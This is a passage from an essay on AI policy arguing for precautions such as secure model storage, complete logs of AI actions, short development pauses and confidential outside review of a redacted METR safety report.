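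For these risks, the equivalent of relief for the unemployed is a precaution that works whichever way things go wrong. Secure storage for models helps against both foreign spies and dishonest employees, and complete records of what AI systems do inside a company help investigators whether the fault lies with the system or with a person. The objection about lasting harm applies here too, because a long halt could delay medical treatments that AI might help find. Amodei, who wants a slower pace, says he entered the field because of such treatments. If the diagnosis is wrong, a short pause does much less harm than a permanent ban, so it takes less confidence to justify.

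Someone outside the company still needs to be able to check the diagnosis. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that most information about AI's risks comes from the companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report. A committee or regulator could read the redacted evidence in confidence, which would address the concern that releasing it would help competitors.
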